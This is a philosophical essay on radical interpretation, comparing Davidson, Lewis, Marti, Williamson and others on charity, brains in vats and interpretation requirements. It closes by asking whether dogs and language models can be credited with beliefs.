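Intuitionists equate the truth of a mathematical statement with the existence of a proof. An intuitionist won't accept "The conjecture is true or it is not true" when nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. In Marti's models this sentence is true in every world, so every subject accepts it. The interpreter has to conclude that her "or" or her "not" lacks its classical meaning. This is reasonable, since she would explain these words differently herself. But he must then treat her sentences containing them as units without parts, and he loses the help that "not *p*" gave him in working out what "Pui pui" meant.

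A logician who accepts a contradiction is a harder case. Suppose she holds that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and not true, but doesn't accept that the moon is made of cheese. In Marti's models, anyone who accepts a sentence and its negation has an empty belief set and accepts every sentence, including the one about the moon, so no interpretation fits her. The interpreter can again say that he guessed wrong about what "not" means. But Marti's reply treats every such disagreement as a difference of language, and she may insist that she uses the word like everyone else and disagrees with them about logic.

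Quine preferred that diagnosis because he thought a translator's mistake is likelier than a logical error shared by a whole tribe. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, compares this to David Hume's argument that false testimony is always likelier than a miracle. Quine's reasoning is persuasive for a tribe whose language the translator barely knows, but less so for one logician whose neighbours all use "not" in the classical way. Marti can't appeal to the neighbours, however, because he assumes that only the subject's own behaviour constrains what her sentences mean. He leaves open whether a similar account would work for other logics.

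### From agreement to truth

Siantonas finds two reasons in Davidson's essays for assuming that a speaker is mostly right. One is that we would have no reason to attribute beliefs to something that showed no tendency to get things right. The other is that what a belief is about depends partly on the speaker's other beliefs. If Kurt says that there is milk in the fridge, but seems not to know that fridges are cold or that milk keeps better in them, the interpreter has little reason to think that he is talking about milk and a fridge. So Kurt needs many other true beliefs even to be mistaken about the milk.

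In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson questioned whether anyone had ever believed that the earth is flat, because people so wrong about the earth might not have been thinking about it. Siantonas objects that a flat earth was a reasonable hypothesis until people had good evidence against it, such as the fact that observers in distant places see different stars. He also points out that Aristotle argued against particular thinkers who believed the earth was flat. People can be badly wrong about something and still be thinking about it if their evidence is poor.

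Both of Davidson's reasons concern only what an interpreter has to assume, and he and Kurt could still share the same mistakes. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson tried to close this gap by imagining an *omniscient interpreter*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter can understand Kurt only by finding that most of Kurt's beliefs agree with his own.
2. Imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause Kurt to hold any given sentence true, and who uses the same method.
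3. He too would find that most of Kurt's beliefs agree with his own.
4. All the omniscient interpreter's beliefs are true.
5. Therefore most of Kurt's beliefs are true.

As Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton pointed out in 1985, the conclusion doesn't follow unless an omniscient interpreter exists. Otherwise the argument shows only that most of Kurt's beliefs would be true if there were one. The third step is also doubtful, because an interpreter who knew all the facts would be in the best position to notice if Kurt were badly mistaken. Davidson could defend the step with his causal theory of content, but anyone who accepts that theory already has a reason to think that perceptual beliefs are mostly true, and doesn't need the omniscient interpreter.

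### The brain in the vat

McGinn attacked Davidson's conclusion with a *reductio*, an argument that a claim is false because it has an absurd consequence. He argued that if charity were compulsory, the traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, would not even arise. According to Siantonas, McGinn wasn't a sceptic himself but didn't believe that anyone could answer the sceptic so easily.

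Davidson would not have found this consequence absurd. Eelink explains that Davidson thought only another belief can support a belief, and that the sceptic is therefore misguided in demanding a more secure foundation. He wrote that anyone who accepts his account of communication can "tell the sceptic to get lost". McGinn's reductio will therefore persuade only readers who already think the sceptic's doubts make sense.

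His example of a deceived subject is more troubling for Davidson. In Siantonas's description, a brain in a vat receives electrical stimulation that gives it experiences like those of ordinary life, and presumably some device turns its activity into speech. Whenever it says "There is a round red thing before me", there is no such thing, but an electrode is sending a certain voltage into the visual area of the brain. As McGinn reads him, Davidson would have to interpret the sentence as true if and only if the electrode is sending that voltage, so the brain would be right whenever it said this.

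McGinn compares the brain with an ordinary person whose own brain goes through exactly the same states. When she says the sentence, she believes that there is a round red thing in front of her. McGinn grants that people's surroundings make some difference to what they believe, but he doesn't accept that two identical brains could have beliefs as different as these. In his own method, the interpreter starts from subjects' experience and assumes that they generally trust it. The interpreter therefore attributes to the brain the false belief that there is a round red thing in front of it.

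On Davidson's causal theory, what a brain in a vat's beliefs are about depends on how long it has been there. Suppose a woman saw real rain for forty years, and someone put her brain in a vat last night. Rain typically caused her beliefs about rain, so they are still about rain, and this morning they are false. The theory therefore allows someone to be wrong about everything around her for a day, and a sceptic can ask how anyone knows that this isn't happening to them today. So some sceptical doubts survive even if Davidson is right, which weakens both McGinn's reductio and Davidson's dismissal of the sceptic.

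McGinn and Davidson's real disagreement is about a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat. McGinn's comparison with the ordinary person is hard to dismiss here, because it doesn't rely on sympathy for scepticism. But on Davidson's later view, such a brain would have no thoughts, true or false, because it has never responded to anything together with another person.

### A reasonable mistake

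Most of the philosophers Siantonas discusses want the interpreter to find people's beliefs reasonable, though not necessarily true. An example from Grandy, who proposed the principle of humanity, shows how these philosophers' accounts differ. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". That man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher out of sight in the garden is also drinking a martini.

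An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would decide that he meant the man in the garden. That is plainly wrong, because Paul has no idea that the man is there.

Under Grandy's principle, the interpreter asks what he would think and say in Paul's place. In that position he might easily mistake the man in front of him for a philosopher, but he would have no opinion about someone he had never seen or heard of. So he concludes that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him. Grandy justified the principle by arguing that the purpose of translation is to predict what people will do. If a translation gives someone beliefs and desires too bizarre for us to connect, we can't predict anything from it.

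Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which he knows the most. On Williamson's view, you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose someone mistakes a screen that shows random weather for a window, and the screen happens to show rain while it is raining. He correctly believes that it is raining but doesn't know it.

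Similarly, Paul could be right about the man in the garden only by luck. But he doesn't know that the man in front of him is a philosopher either, because it isn't true, so Williamson's rule produces a tie when applied to this sentence alone. The interpreter has to break the tie by looking at Paul's other remarks, such as "He has nearly finished his drink", which express knowledge only if they are about the man Paul can see.

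In Robert Williams's 2020 theory, which builds on Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's dispositions to act most rational in light of his experience. Suppose the host has pointed vaguely across the room and told Paul that a philosopher is coming, and Paul walks over to the man in front of him to ask about free will. The belief that this man is a philosopher is reasonable and explains what Paul does, while a belief about the man in the garden would not explain it.

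Siantonas keeps Williamson's emphasis on knowledge but looks at people's habits of thought rather than how much they end up knowing. On his theory, the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know. Reading the timetable at a station is a better way to find out about trains than eavesdropping on the staff, even if the timetable is sometimes wrong. Likewise, judging people by what one can see of them is a fairly good habit that happened to mislead Paul, while forming opinions about unseen strangers is a bad one. An interpreter using this theory can therefore attribute a reasonable false belief to Paul without adding up everything else he knows. The theory covers only beliefs. Siantonas treats actions as evidence of what a person believes, not as part of what makes an interpretation correct.

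All four accounts give the right answer about Paul. They give different answers when what it is reasonable to believe differs from what a person is in a position to know. Siantonas imagines a brain that has been in a vat for decades. It has the experience of seeing a tall woman and thinks "She's tall". By coincidence, a tall woman called Sally is standing in front of the vat. Since it is usually reasonable to believe that things are as they look, Williams's theory seems to imply that the thought is about Sally, and true. Williamson's theory avoids this because the brain has no contact with Sally and so can't know anything about her. Williams can reply by adopting a stricter standard of reasonable belief, but he has not said exactly what that standard is.

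Williamson's rule has a different problem with brains in vats. Maximising knowledge would seem to favour interpreting the brain's sentences as being about electrodes, because the brain might then know a great deal. It would know almost nothing about its surroundings if the sentences were about round red things. Siantonas claims that his own theory has the more natural result that the brain has many beliefs about an external world, many of them false.

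Asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones also brings back the worry that subjects will seem too rational. Williams imagines Lucy, who has viewed a house in York and gone home to Leeds. On one perverse interpretation, she believes nothing exists beyond the small region she can currently perceive or affect. On this interpretation, her beliefs are consistent, and she has a good reason to sign the contract for the house, because she wants to sleep there next Tuesday, when she believes it will exist again.

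Williams can exclude this interpretation only if he holds that some consistent beliefs are irrational in themselves. He must also hold that Lucy would be irrational to suspend judgement about whether the house exists now, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't rule out that she suspends judgement. But a philosopher might sincerely suspend judgement about everything out of sight. An interpreter using Williams's theory would be reluctant to recognise her doubts, much as Marti's interpreter can't recognise that a logician accepts a contradiction.

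### Which beliefs need charity?

Marti finds no counterpart in his account to Davidson's early demand that interpreter and subject agree as much as possible. His interpreter makes assumptions about the subject's perceptual beliefs, but the subject's other beliefs can be false.

Suppose a woman lives in a room where the window is really a screen, and the screen always shows the opposite of the weather outside. Four worlds matter:

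| World | Weather outside | What the window shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | rain |
| 2 | dry | rain |
| 3 | dry | dry |
| 4 | rain | dry |

Suppose a subject's window is really a screen that shows rain only on dry days. She accepts "Pui pui" whenever the screen shows rain, and never when it shows a dry day. An interpreter standing outside, unaware of the screen, may assume that she sees the actual weather. Since she accepts "Pui pui" only on dry days, he will conclude that it means that it is not raining, and his mistake about what she perceives will lead him to count her as right every time she accepts it.

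An interpreter who knows about the screen can use Lewis's definition of evidence. The subject's experience is the same in worlds 1 and 2, so her evidence set is {1, 2} when the window shows rain and {3, 4} when it shows a dry day. At least two interpretations fit what she accepts. She may trust the window, ranking world 1 above 2 and world 3 above 4, and mean that it is raining. In that case she is wrong about the weather every day. Or she may have no opinion about the weather and mean only that the window shows rain, in which case she is always right.

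If the interpreter wants the subject's beliefs to be true, he will interpret her as talking about the window. If he assumes, as McGinn does, that people generally trust their experience, he will conclude that she has false beliefs about the weather.

He can also find out without making either assumption. On a dry day, while the screen shows rain, he moves it aside so that she can see the street behind it. Her evidence set is now {2}. If she still accepts "Pui pui", the sentence is true in world 2, where it is dry, so it can't mean that it is raining. If she stops accepting it, the sentence is false in world 2. But she accepted it earlier, when her evidence set was {1, 2}, so her belief set then must have been {1}, which means she wrongly believed that it was raining.

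To reach this conclusion, the interpreter had to know what she perceived on both occasions, and to assume that her beliefs were consistent and that the sentence kept its meaning. He didn't have to assume that any of her other beliefs were true. He has no such opportunity with a brain that never leaves its vat, so he would have to rely on McGinn's assumption or something like it.

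## What must a theory of interpretation satisfy before it is applied to a new kind of subject?

When the interpreter moved the screen aside, he made assumptions about the woman that nobody would normally question. An interpreter who meets an unfamiliar kind of subject has to check such assumptions, and also whether his theory is any good. Marti offers a procedure for building a theory and three requirements for judging it. He wrote with human speakers in mind, so we have to infer from his definitions what the theory requires of other subjects.

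### Building a theory in five steps

Marti builds each version of his account in the same five steps, and he finds the same steps in most presentations of decision theory.

| Step | With an evidence function and a plausibility order | In decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the models | Worlds, a plausibility order and an interpretation function | Probabilities and utilities |
| 2. Define behaviour | The sentences the subject accepts in each situation | Preferences or choices among acts |
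| 3. Say what behaviour a model generates | She accepts a sentence exactly when it is true in all the most plausible worlds her evidence leaves open | A decision rule, such as maximising expected utility |
| 4. State what the interpreter knows in advance | The evidence function | Often left unstated; in some versions, the subject's utilities |
| 5. Prove which behaviours have a model | For atomic sentences, those that meet the exact covering condition | Representation theorems such as Savage's |

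The first three steps lead from the subject's mind to her behaviour. With the theorem in the fifth step, the theorist can work in the other direction and determine which records of behaviour could have come from such a mind. If real speakers behave in ways the theorem excludes, he can go back to the first step and change the models. Marti did this when he replaced fixed prior beliefs with a plausibility order.

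None of the steps specifies what the subject is made of. Marti says that he isn't modelling what happens in people's brains, and he doesn't judge a model by whether it matches our common-sense idea of belief. The assumption that the subject is human comes in at the fourth step, where the interpreter uses it to work out what the subject perceives.

### Fitting all plausible behaviour

The variety requirement is that an account should interpret every linguistic behaviour a subject might plausibly show. Without it, a theorist who picks a tidy class of models may exclude ordinary speakers without noticing. One plausible behaviour that breaks the condition in the theorem is enough to prove that an account fails. Success is harder to establish because someone has to argue that no such behaviour exists, and Marti usually says only that he can't think of one.

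Decision theorists have long applied a similar test. They developed alternatives to the classical theory when experiments showed that people's choices break its axioms. Writers on radical interpretation rarely mention such a requirement, and Marti suspects this is because they had no formal models that could turn out to be too restrictive.

An apparent counterexample can always have another explanation. The models may be too restrictive, or the interpreter may be wrong about what the subject believes or which of her words means "not". Marti often prefers the second explanation. When the subject is human, our experience of how people talk helps us judge whether he is right. We have no such experience of a new kind of subject, so a theorist could defend any theory by always blaming the interpreter's records. He should therefore decide beforehand what behaviour would count against his theory.

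Marti also mentions the converse requirement, that every behaviour with a model should be one that a subject might plausibly show. He makes little use of it in his dissertation, but it matters more when we are unsure whether something is a subject. Suppose a door creaks in damp weather but never in dry weather. If an interpreter treats a creak as accepting a sentence and includes the dampness of the air in the door's evidence set, he gets a model that fits the door's behaviour perfectly, and in that model the creak means that the air is damp. The existence of a model is therefore no evidence that the door believes anything.

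### Arriving at one interpretation

If two models fit a woman's behaviour but disagree about whether she expects rain, the interpreter hasn't found out what she believes. The determinacy requirement therefore allows at most one model for each behaviour. A critic can show that an account fails by producing two models that fit the same behaviour, but must first say when two models count as different. Marti leaves this open. He uses the requirement only against accounts that leave nearly all of a subject's beliefs or meanings unsettled, so a single unsettled belief would not worry him much.

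Sometimes an interpreter can't work out a subject's beliefs because of the language she speaks. Marti imagines a speaker whose simple sentences are all true in every world on the list. She accepts all of them on every occasion, whatever she believes, so any consistent set of beliefs fits her behaviour, even if the interpreter already knows what her sentences mean. Marti doesn't count this against the account, because her language is unusually poor.

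Marti would like a theorem stating how rich a subject's behaviour must be for all the models that fit it to be similar. This requires a definition of when two models are similar enough to count as one. The definition might use *bisimilarity*, a notion from modal logic on which two models match each other step by step in everything the logic can express. The looser the definition, the less rich the behaviour would need to be. Marti proves no such theorem, so he supports his judgements about determinacy with examples rather than the kind of proofs he gives for his judgements about variety.

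### Starting from what an interpreter could know

The theory doesn't explain what the interpreter knows at the fourth step. The little-input requirement limits this knowledge to what a radical interpreter could have. To apply it, a critic asks how anyone could learn each item at the fourth step before interpreting a word. Marti doesn't apply the requirement strictly to his early versions.

If an inattentive interpreter misses half of what the subject accepts, his records will leave him uncertain, but Marti doesn't regard this as a fault in the theory, which only has to lead from a given behaviour to a model. Marti suggests that Lewis's preference for natural meanings could help an interpreter with incomplete records, but he is less sure that it would resolve an indeterminacy that remained after all the evidence had been collected.

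Davidson also required that the interpreter need only finite evidence and be able to state his theory of the language in a finite space. Marti sets this requirement aside because his formal languages are so simple. From two atomic sentences, a speaker can use "not", "and" and "or" to build endlessly many longer ones, but these have at most sixteen different truth conditions. If a new kind of subject combined its words as freely as people do, Davidson's requirement would apply again, and the interpreter would need rules for single words to meet it.

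### How the requirements conflict

Theorists tend to make their models richer to fit more behaviour. Marti warns that this usually increases indeterminacy, unless the interpreter is also allowed to know more beforehand. The example of the woman in the dark room shows how large the increase is.

The subject sees drops on the window, so her evidence set is {*w*, *v*}, and she accepts "Pui pui". On the simplest model she believes only what she perceives, so the sentence must be true in both *w* and *v*. That leaves two possible meanings, {*w*, *v*} and {*w*, *v*, *u*}. If the model adds a plausibility order, her belief set could also be {*w*} or {*v*}, each of which allows four meanings. The interpreter then has ten combinations of beliefs and meanings to choose from instead of two.

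The interpreter can't return to the simple model, because it doesn't fit the subject if she stops accepting the sentence when she sees that the rain has stopped. If he knew in advance that she infers rain from drops, only four combinations would remain, but a radical interpreter isn't entitled to assume this. His other option is to observe her in more situations, as Marti does. For this he needs no further initial knowledge of her mind, only what she perceives in each new situation.

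The table gives Marti's verdicts on the main versions of his account, leaving aside his worry that people don't accept every logical consequence of what they accept.

| What the interpreter knows besides acceptance | Variety | Determinacy | Little input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Met | Failed | Met |
| What her sentences mean | Failed, if outside facts fix the meanings | Met | Failed, if only her behaviour fixes the meanings |
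| All her beliefs, in many situations | Met | Met | Failed |
| Her perceptual beliefs; she has fixed prior beliefs | Failed | Largely met | Largely met |
| Her perceptual beliefs; she has a plausibility order | Met | Largely met | Largely met |

The last row looks best, and Marti agrees, but its marks are generous because people who reason by probability, or from what they remember, cause problems even there. The marks also assume a human subject. For another kind of creature, the marks in the last two columns depend on whether an interpreter can find out what the creature perceives and observe it in enough different situations.

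### What must be true of the subject

First, the interpreter must be able to recognise when the subject accepts a sentence. So a new kind of subject must do something that amounts to asserting or assenting to a sentence, and the interpreter must be able to distinguish this from the subject's other uses of the same sounds. Marti assumes that the interpreter can recognise acceptance and already has a hypothesis about which expressions mean "not", "and" and "or". Quine gave tests for checking such a hypothesis but, as Marti points out, didn't explain how to form one.

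The acceptance principle connects sentences with beliefs, so an interpreter must establish that a subject's utterances are assertions before applying it. Suppose a creature calls "Rill" whenever it is thirsty and there is no water in sight. An interpreter who treats the call as an assertion will conclude that "Rill" means that there is no water here. But the creature may be asking for water, in which case the interpretation is nearly the opposite of the right one. A creaking door fails the condition more simply, since it asserts nothing.

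The interpreter must also be able to find out the subject's perceptual beliefs before he interprets its sentences. With an unfamiliar creature, he can't just imagine himself in its place. He would have to study its senses, and testing its eyes or ears would show which stimuli reach it but not what it perceives. Marti's method requires him to identify the creature's perceptual beliefs before its other beliefs. But if Lewis is right that the beliefs an experience leads to partly determine what experience it is, he may have to work out both kinds of belief together.

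Marti's models build in a third condition, that sentences keep their meanings from one situation to the next. "It is raining" can still be true today and false tomorrow, because his worlds describe only the subject's circumstances at the time. But its meaning may change if, say, a speaker notices that her neighbours call only heavy rain "rain" and begins to do the same. Marti thinks a theory of such changes would have to explain when they happen and how a change in someone's beliefs can cause them.

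He also describes a way to avoid the problem, which is to say that a subject accepts a sentence if she believes that it expresses something true. The speaker has then only changed her mind about what "rain" means, and the interpreter can treat this like any other change of belief. However, this requires a longer list of worlds, because the worlds must differ in what words mean as well as in the weather.

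The definitions also imply that the plausibility order stays the same throughout. So if a creature learns to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, an interpreter can't combine observations from before and after the change unless he counts what it learned as part of its evidence.

Finally, the situations must vary enough. Marti suggests that a theorem about determinacy would have to require that, for any two worlds, the subject's belief set or evidence set in some situation contains one and not the other. For example, ten yes-or-no facts that can combine freely make 1,024 worlds. Ten situations are enough to separate them all if the subject perceives exactly one fact in each, and a different one each time. But to check directly whether a sentence is true in each world, without guessing how the subject draws conclusions, the interpreter needs 1,024 situations, one for each world,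 in which perception settles all ten facts. An animal that lives in an unchanging burrow may not encounter even ten different situations in its life.

### Facts missing from the list

All of this presupposes that the interpreter has listed the facts the subject responds to. Marti returns to the man who is 1.8 metres tall to show what happens when one is missing. This time *p* means that it is raining, and the subject again accepts neither *p* nor "not *p*", because she doesn't know whether it is. The interpreter has listed only the man's three possible heights, and so takes *p* for a vague sentence and splits the middle world.

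The split model fits her behaviour on this occasion but gets the meaning wrong. The right repair is to combine each of the three heights with rain and with dry weather, which makes six worlds. Her belief set then contains the two in which the man is 1.8 metres tall, and *p* is true in one of them. But the interpreter may be unable to tell that he needs this repair, and Marti leaves that problem unsolved.

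In other cases a missing fact is easier to detect. In the following example, which is not Marti's but follows from his exact covering condition, a creature that can sense magnetic north lives in a round room without windows. The interpreter, who lacks this sense, lists only whether the lamp is on. He observes the creature four times.

| Lamp | Creature faces | Evidence set on his list | Does it accept "Tok"? |
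|---|---|---|---|
| on | north | {on} | Yes |
| on | east | {on} | No |
| off | north | {off} | Yes |
| off | east | {off} | No |

In the first two situations the evidence set is the same, but the creature accepts "Tok" in only one of them. As with the woman who had heard about the sprinkler, no single plausibility order can account for this. Splitting worlds into copies doesn't help, because all the copies of a world enter the evidence set together. If the interpreter charitably asks what he would believe in the creature's place, he will only be misled, because he would notice no difference between facing north and facing east.

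Suppose he adds the creature's heading to the list. There are then four worlds instead of two, and the creature has a different evidence set in each situation. A model then fits, in which "Tok" is true in the two worlds where the creature faces north.

The conflict in the interpreter's records shows only that something is wrong. He might have misheard the creature, the creature might have remembered something, or the meaning of "Tok" might have changed. Even after he notices that the creature's heading matters, he can't be sure that it senses magnetism, because it might be responding to a draught from the north wall. To find out, he could use an electric coil to turn the magnetic field in the room so that a compass points east. If the creature then accepts "Tok" when it faces the east wall, and no longer accepts it when it faces the north wall, it is responding to the field.

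He needs an independent test of this kind because adding facts is too easy. If he gave every situation its own fact, such as the exact time, and assumed that the creature perceived it, no two evidence sets would overlap. Any record of atomic sentences would then have a model in which each sentence is true in exactly those worlds where the creature accepted it. The account would fully meet the variety requirement without explaining anything.

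An interpreter's records may also fail to show that a relevant fact is missing. Suppose the creature happens to face north whenever the lamp is on and east whenever it is off. The interpreter will conclude that "Tok" means that the lamp is on, and all his observations will fit that conclusion. He could discover the mistake only by observing the creature in more varied situations, and he has no particular reason to turn it round.

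### Interpreting a kind

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, argues that an interpreter should look for the interpretation that best fits an individual's whole kind, rather than fitting only that individual's behaviour. He compares this with interpreting a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose that a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. It counts as storing that number because of what it does in calculators of this model. A defective 58C can get into the same state, but there the state has different effects, so someone who studied only that calculator would have no reason to say that the state stores the number. Lewis thinks that it still does, because that is how we interpret the state in the 58C generally.

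An interpreter of people needs a scheme that assigns beliefs, desires and meanings to any member of the kind on the basis of its physical state, not just a list of what one subject, Karl, believes now. The best scheme is the one that does best overall, across individuals, times and ways things might have gone, even if it does badly for Karl. Elliott traces the idea to Lewis's earliest work, which had to allow that a totally paralysed person may be in pain. This is possible because he is in a state that causes the usual pain behaviour in other people, though not in him.

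Lewis presents this as a compromise. We want to allow that a mental state may occasionally lack its usual causes and effects, but we also feel that what Karl believes shouldn't depend on anybody else. On Lewis's view, Karl's states are his own, but other members of his kind help determine which beliefs they are. Exceptions like the defective calculator must be rare, since otherwise there would be no usual role to depart from.

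Karl belongs to many broader and narrower kinds, so it may be unclear which one is relevant, and the best schemes for them may disagree. Lewis accepts that Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate to that extent. We can credit Karl with only the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. Lewis even allows that people's brains might differ so much that Karl's kind includes nobody else. He would accept an individual approach if the facts required it, but not as a matter of principle.

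The choice affects how we interpret the creature in the round room. Suppose that its magnetic organ is damaged and that it accepts "Tok" only when it faces east. An interpreter who follows Marti looks only at the creature's own behaviour. If he assumes that it can tell which way it is facing, he will decide that "Tok" means that it is facing east, and that the creature is always right. An interpreter who follows Lewis would look inside the creature and compare it with others. If it accepts "Tok" when it is in the state that facing north produces in healthy members of its kind, he will conclude that "Tok" means that it is facing north, and that the creature is wrong. An interpreter who has found only one such creature can't make this comparison, so he can't tell whether it is a healthy animal with a word for east or a damaged one with a word for north.

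## Can animals without language and language models be interpreted in this way?

Marti's interpreter starts with two records, one of what a subject perceives and one of the sentences she accepts. If the subject is a dog, the interpreter can record what it perceives but has no accepted sentences to record. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce plenty of sentences, but it is unclear what, if anything, they perceive.

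### Davidson's argument about animals

Suppose a dog watches its owner hide a biscuit under the left of two upturned bowls. An interpreter who knows how well dogs see can say with some confidence what the dog saw. But the dog accepts no sentences, so the interpreter can't use the acceptance principle to test a guess about what it believes. Any guess will fit the record of sentences the dog accepts, because that record is empty.

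Davidson would have said that the interpreter is looking for something that isn't there. He argued in *Thought and Talk* that only creatures with language have beliefs. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) identifies two premises in his argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it interprets what others say.

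Davidson held the first premise because he thought nobody can believe something without understanding that they might be wrong about it. He held the second because he thought the contrast between true and false belief arises only in interpreting other speakers. When Kurt says "Es regnet" on a dry day, his interpreter has to ask whether he is mistaken or means something else, which a dog never has to do with anyone.

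Suppose the owner secretly moves the biscuit. The dog sniffs the left bowl, finds nothing and tries the right one. It seems to have given up a false belief, and it isn't obvious that it had to think the belief was false to do so. Davidson could reply that without this thought the dog has only changed its behaviour, but that reply relies on the first premise, which his critics dispute.

The philosopher Adina Roskies considers several meanings of "concept of belief" and argues, partly from findings about children and animals, that the argument is unsound on each of them. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning from one to another, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. For instance, if having the concept means being able to think about beliefs as true or false, it may well require language, but small children seem to have beliefs before they can do this. If it only means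 being able to notice that things are not as one expected, perhaps every believer has it, but the dog has it too, without language.

*Animals, thoughts and concepts* also finds this argument unconvincing, and defends the intermediate position that animals can have simple thoughts. It takes more seriously the argument that thoughts are *intensional*, which means roughly that how one thinks of a thing matters. Suppose the left bowl is blue and is the oldest bowl in the house. A person might accept "The biscuit is under the blue bowl" without accepting "The biscuit is under the oldest bowl", but it is hard to imagine what a dog could do to show that it believed one and not the other.

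This difficulty need not arise in Marti's models. If the left bowl is both blue and the oldest in every world on the interpreter's list, the two sentences express the same proposition, and he needn't choose between them. This coarse notion of a proposition suits a dog rather well, though it causes trouble with human speakers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that sets of possible worlds could specify the content of a mouse's map-like representation of places.

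### Choices instead of sentences

The interpreter can also record what the dog chooses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes a definition of belief by Robert Stalnaker that doesn't mention language. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

If the interpreter relies on choices instead of acceptance, he no longer has to work out meanings, but he does have to work out desires. If the dog goes to the left bowl, it may believe the biscuit is under it and want the biscuit. Or it may believe the biscuit is under the right bowl and want to avoid it, perhaps because biscuits in this house often contain medicine.

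An evidence function helps here much as it did with "Pui pui", although Marti doesn't apply it to animals. The interpreter puts the biscuit under one of two glass bowls, so that the dog can see where it is. If the dog goes to the biscuit, the dog wants it. The interpreter can then return to the opaque bowls and use the dog's choices to find out what it believes when it hasn't seen everything. He has to assume that the dog still wants biscuits, just as he assumed that "Pui pui" kept its meaning.

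Choices are cruder evidence than acceptance. The woman at the window could decline to accept either "It is raining" or its negation, but a hungry dog with no opinion will probably still try one of the bowls. If it goes left, that may show only that it thinks the biscuit is slightly more likely to be there. The interpreter could put half a biscuit in plain view as a third option. If the dog values a whole biscuit twice as much as half, it should try the left bowl only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the biscuit is there. But this measures degrees of belief, so the interpreter now relies on decision theory and faces its problems of indeterminacy. The dog's choices are also unlikely to reveal whether it has any beliefs about last winter's snow.

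### What does a language model perceive?

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, then usually adjust it using ratings of its answers. A chatbot generates a reply by repeatedly choosing a fairly probable next word or fragment and adding it to the text.

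If a model receives only text, an interpreter could take its evidence to be either the text itself or the facts that the text reports. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) illustrates the difference with a user who tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to list features of Lu. The model might answer that Lu is human, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French.

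To keep things simple, suppose that only two facts matter.

| World | Does the prompt say that Lu is a professor? | Is Lu a professor? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | yes |
| *b* | yes | no |
| *c* | no | yes |
| *d* | no | no |

If the evidence is the text, the model's evidence set is {*a*, *b*}, and the interpreter can attribute to the model the belief that the prompt describes Lu as a professor. The model also believes that Lu is a professor only if it finds *a* more plausible than *b*, that is, if it trusts the prompt. If the evidence is the reported fact, the evidence set is {*a*, *c*}, and the model believes that Lu is a professor however it ranks the worlds. So the beliefs that the interpreter attributes to the model depend on what he decided to count as evidence before he looked at the reply.

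The reported facts are a poor choice of evidence when the report is false. If Lu is a plumber, the actual world is *b*, and the evidence set {*a*, *c*} leaves it out, which Lewis's notion of evidence never allows. The user might also correct himself and say that Lu is a plumber. The prompt then contains two incompatible reports, so the evidence set is empty and the model should accept every sentence. Taking the text as evidence avoids both problems, because a prompt can contain both messages whatever Lu does for a living.

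If the model denies that Lu is a professor after the correction, even though the first message is still in the prompt, then "Lu is a professor" can't simply mean that the prompt contains that claim.

But taking the text as evidence makes determinacy much harder to achieve. No text that the model could receive rules out *a* without *b*, or *c* without *d*, or the reverse. The interpreter can therefore exchange the worlds in each pair, as he could exchange gold and lead in the unopened box. On the ordinary interpretation, the model trusts the prompt and "Lu is a professor" means that she is. After the exchange, the model distrusts the prompt and the sentence means that she isn't, but the model's answers are the same.

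An interpreter of a language model has to consider worlds in which the text it receives is false, because people constantly type false things, whether as fiction, as jokes or by mistake. A sceptic could make a similar point about people, since what anyone sees through a window might be an image on a screen, but an interpreter can normally ignore such worlds.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer a way to connect a model's internal states with things outside the text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes the model's internal states when it processes the word "cat". They think this long causal chain may be enough for those states to represent cats. This would give the interpreter a reason to reject the perverse interpretation of "professor". But he couldn't use it to determine whether the model's evidence includes a particular fact about Lu, since false statements about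 professors have much the same causal history as true ones.

(In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, though it has never seen anything on land. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't understand this message. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view about the octopus, but they point out that it might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.)

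Many models now also take in images, which gives them evidence besides text. In some settings, the text determines the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or describing the board. The moves determine the position, so an interpreter can treat either the moves or the position as the model's evidence.

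*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses another case, a simulated town called Smallville. Its inhabitants are *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Sentences in each agent's memory record what is going on around it, and the interpreter can compare them with the state of the simulation. He can also watch what the agents do. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. For this agent, the interpreter has a record of evidence, many sentences and a record of choices.

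### Which answers count as acceptance?

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that Lu teaches at Harvard, but agrees when another user remarks that Lu has never taught there. Goldstein and Levinstein report that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and they think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

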